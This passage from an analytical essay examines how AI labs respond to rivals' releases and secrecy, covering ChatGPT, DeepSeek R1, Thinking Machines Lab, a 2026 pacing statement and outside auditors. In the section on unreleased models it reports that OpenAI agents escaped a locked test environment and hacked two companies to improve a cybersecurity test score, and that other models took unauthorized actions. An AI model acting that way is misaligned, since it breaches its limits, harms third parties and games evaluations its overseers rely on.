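According to *Book review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. Around 2019 they underestimated how much AI would improve simply by being made larger, and fell behind for a while. They could read OpenAI's papers when they made this mistake, so publishing a result doesn't ensure that rivals will take it seriously.

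They took it seriously after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, quotes Hassabis as saying that week, "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard." The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A promotional video showed Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks after the announcement, and in April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab.

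Google's researchers had largely invented the technology behind ChatGPT, so Google learned little about the technology from its release. Google already had a chatbot called LaMDA that it hadn't released widely. But it did learn that millions of people wanted such a product, and that the product might threaten its search business. A secretive lab can't reveal this to its rivals, however advanced its research is, because it has no customers.

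Google's response may have affected safety too. In January 2023 the New York Times described a Google presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. This is unusually direct evidence that a competitor's product changed a company's caution as well as its speed. But it concerns a plan to release models, and we don't know how much testing Google dropped.

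On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could download the model, and DeepSeek published a paper on its training, so rivals learned what R1 could do and much of the method at the same time. A week later Altman praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. Heads of labs rarely say publicly that a particular rival has made their lab move faster.

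OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days after that post, but Altman had already said in December that it would come out around the end of January. The post is better evidence of a response than the release date is. However, it concerns when OpenAI would ship models it had already built, and doesn't show that OpenAI's research sped up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reacted differently to the same release. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that month, he argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected from the general trend, and he called for stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Like Zilis in 2018, he focused more on slowing the rival down than on speeding up his own work.

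Case reports like these can show who did what and when, and sometimes why, but not what would have happened otherwise. Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 even without ChatGPT, and DeepMind and Google Brain might have merged anyway. Altman's phrase comes closest to showing what would have happened otherwise, because a company can only bring forward a release it had planned for later. But he didn't say which releases he meant or how much earlier they would come.

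The cases also suggest that releases alarm rivals more than secrecy does, but this may be wrong because reactions to releases are easier to see. Labs usually respond to a product by releasing another, while their response to a hidden lab might be a larger budget or a worried email. We know about Musk's 2016 emails only because he later sued OpenAI.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab is a fairer comparison, because its rivals had over a year to react before it released a model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that it raised $2 billion that year at a valuation of $12 billion. It was quieter than most labs but less secretive than SSI. It published some research, and by October 2025 it had begun selling Tinker, a tool for adapting existing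 models.

Most of the known reactions to Thinking Machines Lab came before it released its model. Meta reportedly offered about $1 billion for the company and was turned down, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta then tried to hire the founders individually. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reports that Meta approached Tulloch, a cofounder, with an offer reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that figure "ridiculous". Fortune (2026) reported in January that the lab had also lost Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who returned to OpenAI. By April, Meta had hired five founding members.

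Tulloch also appears in the OpenAI emails. In February 2016 Brockman was trying to hire him from Facebook (now Meta), where he was earning $800,000 a year. If the reported 2025 offer was accurate, his price had risen about three-hundredfold. OpenAI and Facebook were competing for him long before he worked for a secretive lab, so most of that rise must come from the growth of the industry.

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, which anyone can download. The lab wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that the model "is not the strongest overall model available today". In one test, in which people compared web apps without knowing which model had built them, Inkling scored 1257, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, while the leader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 1333. Anyone who had suspected the lab of hiding a model far better than everyone else's now had good reason to doubt it.

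No competitor is on record as speeding up or slowing down because of Inkling. The lab's rivals reacted to its people while the model was still hidden, and apparently did little once they could test it. This doesn't show that they had overestimated the lab's research. Meta was paying for Tulloch's future work, so it could have wanted him just as much if it had known that Inkling would be unremarkable. If Inkling had beaten every other model, the reaction to its release would probably have been much larger.

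The departures may also have slowed the lab down. If Meta and OpenAI hired its staff partly because they were worried about it, the hiring may have reduced the threat, and judging their fears by the finished model would then be misleading.

### Unreleased models in 2026

By 2026 companies with products were also keeping important models to themselves. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. Rivals could be sure the model had done something remarkable, but they couldn't test what else it could do or how often it failed.

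In July, AI labs got more worrying news about unreleased models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare. According to Fortune (2026), models that Anthropic was testing internally had also taken unauthorized actions in the real world.

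A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's and some from Thinking Machines. The next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including Sutskever's.

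The signatories asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI development if that became necessary, but they didn't promise to slow down themselves. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they thought that competition made it hard for any company or country to hold back alone, and that companies would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to an agreement. Sutskever's signature suggests that he would welcome such a system, but his rivals can't tell from it how fast SSI is working.

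ChatGPT and R1 had made competitors hurry, but calls for restraint followed these disclosures. One possible reason is that rivals hope to gain from matching a popular product, whereas an escaped model could hurt them all. The incidents may not have led to the statement, though. Its organizers probably needed more than a week to write it and gather over a thousand signatures, so they may well have started before OpenAI disclosed the escape.

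OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. That November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now ran without live internet access. No rival is known to have paused in response.

The pause was a weak test of whether other labs would follow. A rival that took two weeks to confirm it would have found it already over. OpenAI had also stopped to fix its own problem and hadn't asked anyone to join it. Customers would not have noticed the pause, because OpenAI kept selling models it had already trained. Rivals could detect a pause from a lack of new products only if it lasted for months, so for short pauses OpenAI is almost as hard to check on as SSI.

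### What outside auditors would reveal

Outside auditors could see work inside AI labs that customers can't. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire such auditors by the end of December and to set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.

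Rivals don't learn about a company's progress just because it hires an auditor. The commitments cover having auditors but not publishing their findings, and an audit of internal controls may not measure how capable a model is. Fudenberg and Koh's proposal for revealing internal progress requires competitors to learn the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows that outside assessors can report publicly on risks at AI companies, but an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement would need permission to do so.

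Rivals might still benefit from hearing only about a company's precautions. If an auditor publicly confirmed that the company had finished its safety tests and could shut down its models quickly, they would have less reason to cut their own precautions to beat it.

The accord doesn't cover SSI and Thinking Machines, the labs whose progress is hardest to see, because they are not among the six companies that signed it. Nvidia has invested in SSI, and Google's parent owns part of it, but their commitments apply only to their own companies.

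Small labs could still hire auditors voluntarily. A lab that let an auditor publish one figure, such as its best model's score on a standard test, would be making a checkable statement, like Grossman's apple seller. SSI has not done so yet. If several small labs published such figures and one refused, competitors might suspect it had something to hide, unless it had promised secrecy from the start.
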